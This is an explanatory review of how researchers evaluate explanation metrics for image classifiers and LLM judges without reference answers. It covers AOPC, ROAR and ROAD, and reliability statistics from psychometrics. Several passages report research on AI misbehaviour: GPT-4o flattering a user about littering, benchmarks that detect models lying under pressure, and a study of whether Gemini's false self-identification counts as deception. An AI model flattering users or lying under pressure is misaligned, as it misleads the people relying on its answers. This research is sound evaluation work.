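# Testing explanation metrics and choosing automated judges without reference answers

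## What does it mean to evaluate an evaluator without right answers?

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely on automatic evaluators, programs that score some property of a model's output. Evaluators can be wrong, and the usual way to check them is to compare their scores with correct ones. But for some properties there is no answer key. Nobody can look up the correct explanation of why a neural network gave a certain output, or which of a chatbot's statements were honest. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) defines meta-evaluation as "the process of evaluating the evaluation method", and without an answer key this has to be done indirectly. Much of its vocabulary comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests, which has long dealt with quantities such as intelligence that no one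 can observe directly.

The problem takes much the same form for two kinds of evaluator: explanation metrics and automated judges.

### A heat map and a flattering answer

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "ship", with a probability. The network combines the pixels using thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and reading these parameters does not tell a person why the network labelled this picture a ship. An attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature, here each pixel, a number for its importance to one output. Shown as colours over the picture, these numbers form a heat map, also called a saliency map. Many methods produce such maps, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) points out that different methods give different maps for the same picture and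 output, so an analyst needs some way to choose between them.

An explanation metric scores the quality of an explanation. Usually the score is meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does. One common metric blanks out pixels in order of their importance on the heat map and records how fast the classifier's confidence in "ship" falls. A steeper fall gives the map a better score.

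Metrics of this sort can contradict each other. Hedström and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits pasted onto photographic backgrounds, produced heat maps with three attribution methods, and scored the maps with two faithfulness metrics. The Gradient method, which computes how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output, ranked first under one metric and last under the other. Both rankings cannot be right, and which one to believe cannot be determined from the scores alone.

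An automated judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate other models' outputs. Its verdict is a score, a label, or a preference between two answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) describes the judge's input as an item, a criterion, and optionally a reference answer. Cases without a reference answer are the hard ones.

In *Social Sycophancy* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues describe a user who found no bins in a park, left bags of trash on a tree branch, and asked whether this was wrong. The chatbot GPT-4o replied that the user was not at fault and called the intention to clean up commendable. A human answering the same question said the user was at fault, because visitors to a park without bins are expected to carry their trash home. To measure such flattery across thousands of answers, Cheng and colleagues used a language model as a judge to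 label features such as emotional validation. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a later work on relationship advice, includes a similar prompt that asks the judge to output 1 if a response is emotionally validating and 0 if it is not.

### Why the right answers are missing

Ground truth is the correct explanation or verdict that could be used to check an evaluator. For the classifier, people have labelled the test photographs, so a developer can count how often the network's labels match theirs. There are no comparable reference answers for the heat map. A person can outline the ship, but the network may have relied on the water, in which case a faithful map would highlight the water. Networks also learn non-linear combinations of features, so the effect of one pixel depends on the others and their contributions can't be neatly separated.

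Artificial data are of limited help. Hedström and colleagues note that even when the makers of a dataset know which features matter, the resulting labels may not match how the trained network reaches its decisions. In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues generated images by fixed rules so that they could work out the true maps. They could do this only for very simple models, and their findings did not carry over to more complex ones.

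How hard it is to check a judge depends on the property it is judging. Sycophancy means that a model adapts its answer to please the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. If the user has claimed that 1 + 1 = 3, anyone can see whether the model agreed. The park question has no such fact to check against. For posts like it, Cheng and colleagues used the top comment on the original web forum as a stand-in for ground truth. They also had human answers to another 3,027 open-ended advice questions for comparison, but chose not to treat them as correct.

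Honesty is even harder to evaluate, because it concerns whether what a model states matches what it believes. If a model believes a false claim and repeats it, the model is inaccurate but honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, infer the model's belief from its answers to neutral questions, and count a contradictory statement under pressure as a lie. They checked the language-model steps by hand on 150 examples, and the final result agreed with the manual one in 86.4% of cases. This check tests how well the judge reads the transcripts, but not whether the neutral answers reveal a belief that the model still holds under pressure.

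Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe cases where it is hard to tell whether a model is being dishonest. In one, they instructed Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. Its later claims to be Qwen look like lies, but they found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise and concluded that the instructions had probably changed what it believed about itself. In another, Gemini had to play a secret agent who conceals a security breach from the President, and it wrote the scene like fiction, even describing the agent's posture. Hiring more annotators would not settle whether such answers are dishonest. They consider sycophancy easier to measure because it shows in behaviour, though someone still has to decide how much agreement is too much.

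### Reliability and validity

Suppose a bathroom scale always reads 5 kg too high. A person who weighs 70 kg steps on it ten times and reads 75 kg each time. The scale is perfectly reliable, meaning that its results stay consistent under conditions that should not change them. But it is not a valid measure of weight, because a valid instrument measures the property it is supposed to measure, and this one shows weight plus 5 kg.

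A little algebra shows why repetition cannot expose the fault. Write a reading as X = T + b + E, where T is the true weight, b is the constant error, and E is a random error that averages zero and has no connection with T. Psychometricians define the reliability coefficient as the share of the variation in readings that comes from true differences between people:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

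The coefficient does not depend on the constant b, so a scale with b = 5 gets the same coefficient as a scale with b = 0. Only weighing an object of known weight can distinguish them. In the terms that Chehbouni and colleagues take from measurement theory, random errors affect reliability and systematic errors affect validity.

Reliability is still necessary. If the scale showed 62, 75 and 81 kg within one minute, at most one reading could be right, and the user would not know which. Under the assumptions above, the correlation between reading and true weight equals the square root of the reliability coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.49 gives a correlation of 0.7. Averaging many readings reduces the random part of the error but does not change b. Failing a reliability test can therefore disqualify an evaluator, but passing one is weak evidence in its favour. A judge that outputs 0 for every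 answer would be as consistent as the thermometer welded to a fixed reading that *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes.

A constant error like the bathroom scale's does no harm when the user only wants to know who is heavier. People mostly use explanation metrics and judges for similar comparisons, such as which attribution method is more faithful or which chatbot flatters less. Systematic errors distort these rankings when they vary with something irrelevant, as if the scale added 5 kg only for people in red coats.

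The judge for emotional validation may have a fault of this kind. *FIGS* (2026), a work on measuring sycophancy without penalising empathy, reports that the judge responds to any acknowledgment of the user's feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. A chatbot that kindly tells the park visitor they should have taken their trash home could then score as more sycophantic than one that says so coldly. Cheng and colleagues guard against this in part by comparing models with people. The models offered validation in 76% of cases and human advisers in 22%. But a warm and candid model would still score above the human rate.

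Human agreement with the judge does not remove this doubt. Cheng and colleagues had three annotators label 150 examples for each behaviour, and the judge matched the majority label more than 83% of the time for each. But the annotators, like the judge, were deciding whether a feature such as validation was present. Their labels therefore support the claim that the judge detects validation, but provide little evidence about whether validation is a good sign of sycophancy. The human standard may also be flawed. Chehbouni and colleagues found that researchers who test judges on one well-known collection of human-scored summaries give the judges a different definition of "fluency" from the human annotators' definition, or none at all.

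### The Challenge of Unverifiability

Hedström and colleagues trace the lack of a direct test for explanation metrics to the order in which the results arise. They describe a chain of three steps:

- The model f, with parameters θ, turns an input x into a prediction: f(x; θ) = ŷ.
- The explanation method Φ, with settings λ, turns the input, the model and the prediction into an attribution: Φ(x, f, ŷ; λ) = ê.
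- The metric Ψ, with settings τ, turns all of this into a score: Ψ(Φ, x, f, ŷ; τ) = q̂.

In the ship example, we can inspect the photograph x, and its label shows whether the prediction ŷ is correct, so the authors call the spaces of inputs and models verifiable. The heat map ê has no such label, so the space of explanations is unverifiable. The score q̂ depends on the heat map and inherits the problem. A high score might come from a faithful map under a sound metric or from a poor map under a lenient one, and we cannot tell which from the score alone. The authors call this inherited problem the Challenge of Unverifiability. Because of it, we cannot directly check a metric's accuracy, and hence its validity.

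Reliability can still be tested because doing so doesn't require knowing the correct score. One can keep the explanation method, the metric and their settings fixed, change only the photograph or the network's parameters, and compare the scores. The score should stay about the same if the change is noise so faint that the network still returns "ship", but it should move if the change is large enough to alter the label. The MetaQuantus test suite builds on these two expectations.

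The expectations assume that a disturbance was minor if the label stayed the same. An unchanged label is evidence of this, but a network could reach "ship" by a different route after the noise, and a faithful heat map would then have to change. The test is label-free in that it needs no correct explanations, but it still relies on a belief about which changes matter to the network. Hedström and colleagues caution that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid.

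Their argument concerns attributions, but a similar chain runs from a user's question to a model's answer to a judge's verdict. Anyone can read the question and the answer, but the verdict depends on the belief behind the answer, or on the point at which kindness becomes flattery, and neither can be read directly from the text. One response is to have another language model review the verdicts. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) survey such "judges of judges" in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, and observe that studies have rarely scrutinised judges' verdicts beyond comparing them with human labels. A reviewing model may catch careless reasoning, but its own verdicts also lack ground truth, and the survey lists the models' shared biases as one of the unsolved problems.

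Even reliability takes care to measure. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten elements. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct marks. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of the elements. A standard coefficient of internal consistency, which reflects how far the checklist elements agree in ranking the answers, was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the correct marks. The coefficient therefore mainly reflected a property of the collection of answers rather than the judge's reliability. With one judge under one prompt, nothing about the judge varies, so the data cannot isolate its contribution. Zhu argues that learning about the judge itself without labels requires varying the conditions under which it works, such as the wording of its instructions.

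### The evidence that remains

Without right answers, researchers can still gather several kinds of indirect evidence. They can vary arbitrary settings, such as the colour that replaces a blanked-out pixel, and see whether the ranking of the heat maps stays the same. They can repeat a measurement, either on more images or by having the judge assess the same answer again, and calculate how well the results agree. They can also reformat an answer or scramble an image, and check that the score responds to harmful changes but not to harmless ones. Another test is to introduce a fault deliberately, such as a wrong explanation, and see whether the evaluator marks it down. Researchers can also compare evaluators, since two judges that give opposite verdicts on the same answer cannot both be right, although two that agree may share a mistake. Finally, they can pay people to label a small sample,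 as large as the budget allows, which provides some ground truth if the people are answering the right question.

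## How do explanation metrics work, and how much do arbitrary settings change their scores?

Most faithfulness metrics assume that if an explanation has identified the features a model relied on, changing those features should change the model's output. To compute a score, the user must choose how to change the features, in what order to change them, and how to measure the effect. These choices can reverse the ranking of explanations.

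### Removing the important parts first

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed a procedure that many later metrics follow. For the ship photograph, it works like this:

1. Record the classifier's score for "ship" on the untouched photograph.
2. Divide the photograph into small regions and rank them by their importance on the heat map.
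3. Overwrite the top region with other pixel values and record the score again.
4. Continue down the ranking, leaving the earlier regions overwritten, until L regions are gone.
5. Average the falls in the score.

If s(x) is the score on the original input and xₖ is the input after k replacements, the result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [s(x) − s(xₖ)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

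Suppose the network's score starts at 0.9. With one heat map, replacing the first region lowers the score to 0.4 and replacing the second lowers it to 0.2, so AOPC is (0 + 0.5 + 0.7)/3 = 0.4. With another map, the score falls to 0.8 and then 0.2, so AOPC is about 0.27. The first map gets the better AOPC because replacing its top region lowered the network's score more. Samek and colleagues used regions of 9 × 9 pixels, filled them with random values, and averaged the result over many images.

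AOPC depends only on the order of the features. Two other metrics also use the sizes of the attributions. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness correlation. The user draws many random sets S of features, all of the same size, and replaces the features in each set with baseline values. Writing φᵢ for the attribution of feature i and x∖S for the altered input, the metric is

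faithfulness correlation = corr( Σ φᵢ over i in S, s(x) − s(x∖S) )

The correlation is high when the sets with the largest total attribution also cause the largest falls. Doubling every attribution would leave it unchanged. Infidelity is stricter, because it treats the attributions as a forecast of how far the score will fall. If I is the amount subtracted from each feature, drawn at random from a distribution that the user chooses, then

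infidelity = average of ( Σ φᵢIᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Lower infidelity is better. Yeh and colleagues introduced this metric in 2019, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare it with two metrics that DeYoung and colleagues devised for text in 2020. Those two evaluate a rationale R, a set of words singled out as the basis for the model's prediction:

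comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A classifier might score the film review "the plot drags but the acting is superb" as 0.9 positive, with "superb" as the rationale. If deleting "superb" lowers the score to 0.3, comprehensiveness is the drop from 0.9 to 0.3, or 0.6, and a higher value is better. If "superb" alone scores 0.85, sufficiency is the drop from 0.9 to 0.85, or 0.05, and a lower value is better, even though the name suggests the opposite.

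### The settings a user must choose

None of these formulas can be computed until the user has made several further choices.

- **Replacement value.** A computer can't leave a pixel empty, so something has to take its place. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list zero, the average over the data, a sample from the training data and a blurred copy of the image among the common reference values.
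- **Order of removal.** The user can remove the most relevant features first, in which case a good explanation makes the score fall quickly, or the least relevant first, in which case the score should stay high for as long as possible.
- **Number of features per step.** Samek and colleagues overwrote whole regions and stopped at 15.7% of the image, while other researchers go pixel by pixel to the end. Faithfulness correlation needs a set size instead.
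- **Normalisation.** A score that starts at 0.4 can fall by at most 0.4, and one that starts at 0.9 can fall by 0.9. Without rescaling, images on which the classifier was confident weigh more in the average.
- **Retraining.** The user can show the altered inputs to the original network or train a new network on them first.

A model with two features can show how the replacement value affects a metric's scores. The model's score is 3a + 2b, which is 9 for the input a = 1, b = 3. In the data, a averages 0 and b averages 2.5. One explanation ranks b first, and a rival ranks a first.

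| | Fall when a is replaced | Fall when b is replaced | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace by zero | 3 | 6 | b first |
| Replace by the mean | 3 | 1 | a first |

With L = 2 and zero as the replacement, AOPC is (0 + 6 + 9)/3 = 5 for the ranking that starts with b and (0 + 3 + 9)/3 = 4 for the other ranking. With the mean as the replacement, the values are (0 + 1 + 4)/3 ≈ 1.7 and (0 + 3 + 4)/3 ≈ 2.3, so the order reverses. Faithfulness correlation changes even more, from +1 with zero to −1 with the mean, for the attribution a = 3, b = 6 and sets of one feature.

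This example has no noise, and the model is simple enough that anyone can see what it does. Choosing the setting with the most consistent scores, as one could with the MetaQuantus criteria, would not help, because each setting gives the same answer every time.

Attribution methods also need reference values. In this model, the contributions of a and b are 3 and 6 relative to zero, and 3 and 1 relative to the mean. If the attribution and the metric use the same reference, whether zero or the mean, the faithfulness correlation here is therefore +1, again with sets of one feature. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on such assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

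### Reversals in real image classifiers

The same reversal occurs in practice. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, compared heat maps from two methods, using ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. RISE covers random parts of an image and records the effect on the output, while Grad-CAM uses gradients inside the network. They removed the most relevant pixels first and replaced them with either a heavily blurred copy of the photograph or the constant colour that becomes zero after preprocessing. On a photograph of a flamingo, changing only this replacement reversed which method scored better. So did keeping the blur and removing the least relevant pixels first.

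Both replacements passed the usual test for neutrality, since the classifier gives the target label almost no probability when either one covers the whole image. But two replacements can pass this test and still affect a half-covered photograph differently. A mismatch between the replacement used to make a map and the one used to score it does not explain the result, because RISE maps made with the constant colour scored better under the blur than under that same colour.

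Brunke and colleagues show these reversals on individual images but do not count how often they occur, so we know that reversals can happen but not whether they are typical. Tomsett and colleagues had earlier compared the average colour with random noise as replacements and found that the choice affected scores. RISE was also unstable. Brunke and colleagues ran it three times on each of 1,000 random photographs, using 32,768 random masks per run, and by their criterion the three heat maps agreed for only 389 photographs. Some of the uncertainty in a comparison can therefore come from the heat map, before any metric is applied.

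### When the altered image looks like nothing the network has seen

A photograph with a grey patch in place of the hull is out of distribution, meaning it differs from everything in the network's training data. The score for "ship" may fall because the hull is gone or because the patch disturbs the network in some unrelated way, and the curve looks the same in both cases.

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, tried to bound the second effect. They blurred up to 40% of each image, starting with the most important pixels, and measured the area above ResNet-50's accuracy curve. The best of the four attribution methods scored 0.173, and blurring pixels in random order scored 0.081, nearly half as much. Random blurring also destroys some relevant pixels, so artifacts account for only part of the 0.081.

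To separate the effect of lost information from the damage done by blurring itself, Brocki and Chung measured how much accuracy fell when they blurred the least important pixels first. Little of that fall should come from lost information, so it gives a rough upper limit on the damage from blurring. The blurred areas also have different shapes depending on whether the least or most important pixels are blurred first. Brocki and Chung corrected for this by using masks from other photographs, shifted by 10 to 100 pixels so that they carried no information about the picture being tested. Subtracting the resulting limit gives a range for the part of each score that reflects lost information.

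| Order of removal | Measured score | Largest artifact | Range for lost information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 17.3 | 1.0 | 16.3–17.3 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 16.8 | 1.0 | 15.8–16.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.8 | 1.6 | 13.2–14.8 |
| Gradient | 12.6 | 1.7 | 10.9–12.6 |
| Random | 8.1 | 3.0 | 5.1–8.1 |

Only the two SmoothGrad variants overlap; both average the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The rest of the ranking would hold even if the artifacts were as bad as the bound allows. The bound assumes that a borrowed mask disturbs the network as much, on average, as a mask made for the image. It also applies to only one strength of blur. A weak blur removes little information, while a strong one is more likely to create artifacts. Brocki and Chung chose a strength at which accuracy fell to zero on fully blurred images.

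A year later, in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023), they got a less reassuring result by changing how the network was trained. They blacked out random pixels and squares in some of the training images so that the network would be used to such damage before the test. Their metric was the area between two curves of the network's output, one for removing the most important pixels first and one for removing the least important first. On Food101, a collection of food photographs, Integrated Gradients scored 22.6 when they ignored the sign of the attributions and 11.6 when they kept it. The new training reversed that order, with scores of 29.4 and 67.7 respectively.

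The curves suggest why. A signed attribution marks some pixels as evidence against the label, so removing those pixels first should raise the network's output. The output fell immediately with ordinary training but rose before falling with the new training, which fits the idea that artifacts had previously hidden the effect. Among the unsigned methods, squared SmoothGrad ranked first and the plain gradient last under both kinds of training, so this ranking doesn't conflict with the earlier one, which covered only unsigned maps.

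However, training on damaged images produces a different network with different heat maps. On Food101, its accuracy was 81.5% instead of 83.5%. A ranking of explanations for the new network may not hold for the old one, so an auditor who must evaluate a network already in use can't use this remedy.

### Retraining, and how a mask can give the answer away

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed another remedy, Remove and Retrain (ROAR). The user computes a heat map for every image, removes the pixels it marks as most important, trains a new classifier on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new classifier is trained on images with grey patches, the patches should no longer be unfamiliar to it. If it still does well, the removed pixels were apparently not essential. ROAR repeats the training for each share of removed pixels, which takes a lot of computation. It also measures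 what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may include information the original network did not use.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a flaw in the procedure. For example, a classifier might have to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good heat map highlights the object, so the user removes pixels on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The object is gone, but the new classifier can infer its position from where pixels are missing. Its accuracy stays high, so the good heat map gets a bad score.

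They express this in terms of mutual information, written I( ; ), which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurate the new classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the user wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape, and the third offsets it if the mask is hard to recover from the image. But when every removed pixel has the same colour, the mask is visible, so the third term vanishes and the information leaked by the mask's shape counts in full.

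The leak was large. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on the masks alone, without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy for one attribution method, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full images. The same method ranked last of four when they removed the most relevant pixels first and retrained, and first when they removed the least relevant first. A leak would produce this pattern because it raises accuracy, which counts against a heat map in the first test and in its favour in the second.

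Rong and colleagues' alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, plus a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together. They then compared the rankings of eight attribution methods under different settings, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

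| Rankings compared | One fixed colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most vs least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most vs least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Changing the filler therefore removed much of the disagreement over the order of removal and most of it over retraining. ROAD skips retraining for this reason, and took 33 seconds instead of 3,903 to evaluate one attribution method. Leakage can't explain every row, because a network that is never retrained can't learn from the masks. In the second row, the more likely cause is that the fixed colour looks unfamiliar to the network.

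Agreement between settings is evidence of reliability, but two removal orders that use the same filler could still share its faults. Rong and colleagues also note that full agreement may not be desirable, since one heat map may be good at finding important pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones.

Later work still leaves users with settings to choose. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) proposes perturbing pixels instead of deleting them, but the user must then choose how strongly to perturb them. For tables, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports a weak to moderate relationship between average faithfulness scores and the number of columns. Scores from a table with ten columns and a table with a thousand may therefore not be quite comparable.

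### Disagreement without measurement error

Shanklin and colleagues argue that not all these reversals are measurement faults to be removed by finding the right settings. In their view, "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation should tell its reader about the model, and many settings implicitly decide this. In the two-feature example, both rankings correctly describe the same model. Feature b matters more if the reader wants to know how this input differs from one where both features are zero, and a matters more if the comparison is with the average case.

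To make such choices visible, they rewrite metrics in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 over ω ∼ ν of [ℓ(ω; s)]

Here e is the explanation, and the other symbols stand for three components:

- The comparisons, drawn from a distribution ν, are the altered inputs that the user sets against the original. In AOPC they are the photographs with the top 0, 1, 2, …, L regions overwritten.
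- The assessment ℓ turns the model's response to each comparison into a mark for the explanation. AOPC uses the fall in the score, and infidelity uses the squared error of the forecast with a minus sign.
- The aggregation 𝒜 combines the marks into one number, usually by averaging. Faithfulness correlation takes a correlation instead.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in this form without changing how each one ranks explanations. Comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in their comparisons.

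They also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can contradict one another. Their model has four features, each on or off, and scores 20 when all are on. Switching off one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. With only two features on, the score is 1 for the first and second, 7 for the second and third, 6 for the third and fourth, and 5 for the first and fourth. They compare three attributions, treating the two features with the highest values in each as the rationale.

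| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each metric ranks a different attribution first. The first attribution predicts the effect of each individual feature exactly, but its top two features have almost no effect on their own, because the first needs others to be effective. Switching on a feature never lowers the score, so the disagreement does not depend on an erratic model. Every number is also exact, so better sampling or a better filler could not make the metrics agree.

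This gives a way to sort the disagreements in the experiments into errors and legitimate differences. If two scores would still differ after each had been computed perfectly, they measure different things. The leak through the mask is an error, since people don't read a heat map to learn how well the outline of the masked area predicts the class. Bhatt and colleagues sample only some of the possible feature sets, and the resulting inaccuracy is also an error. Removing the most relevant features first tests whether the model depends on them, while removing the least relevant first tests whether the remaining features are enough, so part of the gap between 0.61 and 1 may be legitimate. Shanklin and colleagues say that differences caused by the replacement value can be either errors or legitimate, depending on the setting and the method.

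Their broader claim is that the metrics share one concept of faithfulness and differ only in how they fill in its details. This conclusion depends partly on how they define the functional, which covers only metrics that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. It excludes ROAR, which trains new models. It would also exclude the view that an explanation is faithful only if it matches the network's internal computation, which is a disagreement about the concept itself.

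### A notice to a rejected borrower

If the settings express a claim, the explanation's purpose might determine them. Shanklin and colleagues test this idea on credit denials. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the denial, and those reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons when a machine-learning model scores applicants. Their method takes the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile, and divides it among factors such as credit history and debt. Each factor's share, called its Shapley value, is the average change in the score when that factor switches from the reference value to the applicant's, taken over all orders in which the factors could switch. The denial notice then names the factors with the largest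 shares.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure for choosing an explanation contains a metric, because it picks exactly the notices that maximise a variant of faithfulness correlation. One can therefore ask what justifies its comparisons.

The legal context helps in choosing the reference profile, because the notice must explain why the applicant was denied rather than approved, and one purpose of the law is to show applicants where they fell short. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the reference should lie near the threshold for approval. The bank's researchers allow this, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each variable. However, the official interpretation of the rules gives two example methods and requires neither. One compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score, and the other compares the applicant with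 all applicants.

Profiles "near the threshold" can also give opposite answers. Suppose 3a + 2b is a risk score and the lender denies anyone above 7. An applicant with a = 1 and b = 3 scores 9. Profiles with a = 1/3 and b = 3, or with a = 1 and b = 2, both score exactly 7 and pass. Comparing the applicant with the first profile attributes the whole difference in score to a, while using the second attributes it to b. Choosing the nearer one favours a, but measuring b in units twice as large would make that same rule favour b.

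Context helps even less when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice that gives two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Correcting the entry for credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that entry was a mistake, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

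Ranking factors by their individual effects would solve this case but fail when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Fixing only one would not remove the penalty, so the ranking would show no effect for either factor. Shanklin and colleagues find reasons on both sides without settling the matter. They leave the assessment and the aggregation in the bank's procedure for future work.

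A credit notice has a purpose that is unusually well defined by a statute, an official commentary and a known threshold. The ship photograph has no passing score that could guide the choice of a reference image. A developer who suspects that the network relies on the water can still replace it with something specific, such as a dry dock, and measure how much the score falls. This tests the effect of replacing water with a dry dock, and a different background could give a different result.

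## Do explanation metrics agree with themselves and with each other?

A user who can't justify one setting over another can still check how much depends on the choice. Tomsett and colleagues drew on psychometrics to design statistical tests of whether a metric ranks explanations the same way from one photograph to the next, and whether different metrics give the same ranking.

### Photographs as raters

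In their analogy, the network is the person taking the tests. Each attribution method is a test, the metric is the scoring rule, and each photograph is a rater who gives all the tests.

Inter-rater reliability is then the agreement between photographs about which methods are better. For each photograph, the user ranks the methods by their metric scores, and then computes Krippendorff's alpha over all the rankings:

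α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement between photographs and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For rankings without ties, each is an average squared difference between ranks. Suppose two photographs give three methods the ranking A, B, C and a third gives A, C, B. A's ranks are all equal, while B's (2, 2, 3) and C's (3, 3, 2) each contain two pairs that differ by 1, so Dₒ, averaged over the nine within-method pairs, is 4/9. Pairing all nine ranks regardless of method gives Dₑ = 1.5, so alpha is about 0.70. If the third photograph gave C, B, A instead, alpha would be about −0.19, even though the other two still agreed. An alpha of 1 means identical rankings, and with many photographs 0 means agreement no better than chance.

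Inter-method reliability is the extent to which different methods' scores rise and fall together across photographs. Tomsett and colleagues measured it with Spearman's ρ, which correlates the scores' ranks. If method A scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on four photographs and method B scores 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the second and third photographs swap ranks and ρ is 0.8.

Internal consistency reliability measures how well two metrics' scores correlate when both score the same heat maps, made by one method for many photographs. If one metric ranks four maps 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other ranks them 2, 4, 1, 3, the rank correlation ρ is 0, and a map's rank under one metric doesn't help predict its rank under the other.

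Tomsett and colleagues did not measure test-retest reliability, the agreement between repeated measurements, because their network and attribution methods return the same result every time. But a metric can itself involve randomness, so *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024), which covers explanations built from concepts instead of pixels, computes the same measure twice for each concept to check its test-retest reliability.

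### Four attribution methods and an edge detector

For their experiment, Tomsett and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. It classified 86% of the test images correctly. They compared four attribution methods:

- sensitivity analysis, which uses the size of the gradient at each pixel
- gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value
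- deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output score back through the network to the pixels
- SHAP, which approximates Shapley values

As a baseline they added an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a photograph without using the network at all.

They scored the maps for all 10,000 test images with AOPC in both removal orders, replacing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels. They also used a version of faithfulness correlation that replaces one pixel at a time, on 100 randomly chosen pixels. The replacement was either the dataset's average colour or a random colour.

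Averaged over all images, the rankings depended on the removal order and the replacement colour. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient × input ranked first with the average colour and SHAP ranked first with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, both replacements gave the same ranking, but it was the opposite of the one from the other removal order, with the edge detector best and gradient × input worst. An edge map would look the same for any network, so there is little reason to consider it the most faithful explanation of this one unless the network relied on edges.

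Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. First, edge-like maps mark large patches of even colour as irrelevant, and overwriting such patches with the average colour removes little information. Second, gradient × input and SHAP assign negative values to some pixels, so this removal order starts with the most negative ones. Both methods did worse than random removal overall, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or lower.

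The agreement between individual images was low under every setting. These are the alpha values for the four attribution methods, without the edge detector:

| Metric | Average colour | Random colour |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.06 | 0.15 |
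| AOPC, least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Researchers often regard an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. Replacing more pixels raised the agreement. Using random colours as replacements lowered it when the most relevant pixels were replaced first, perhaps because random colours add noise. They raised it when the least relevant pixels were replaced first, which Tomsett and colleagues found difficult to explain.

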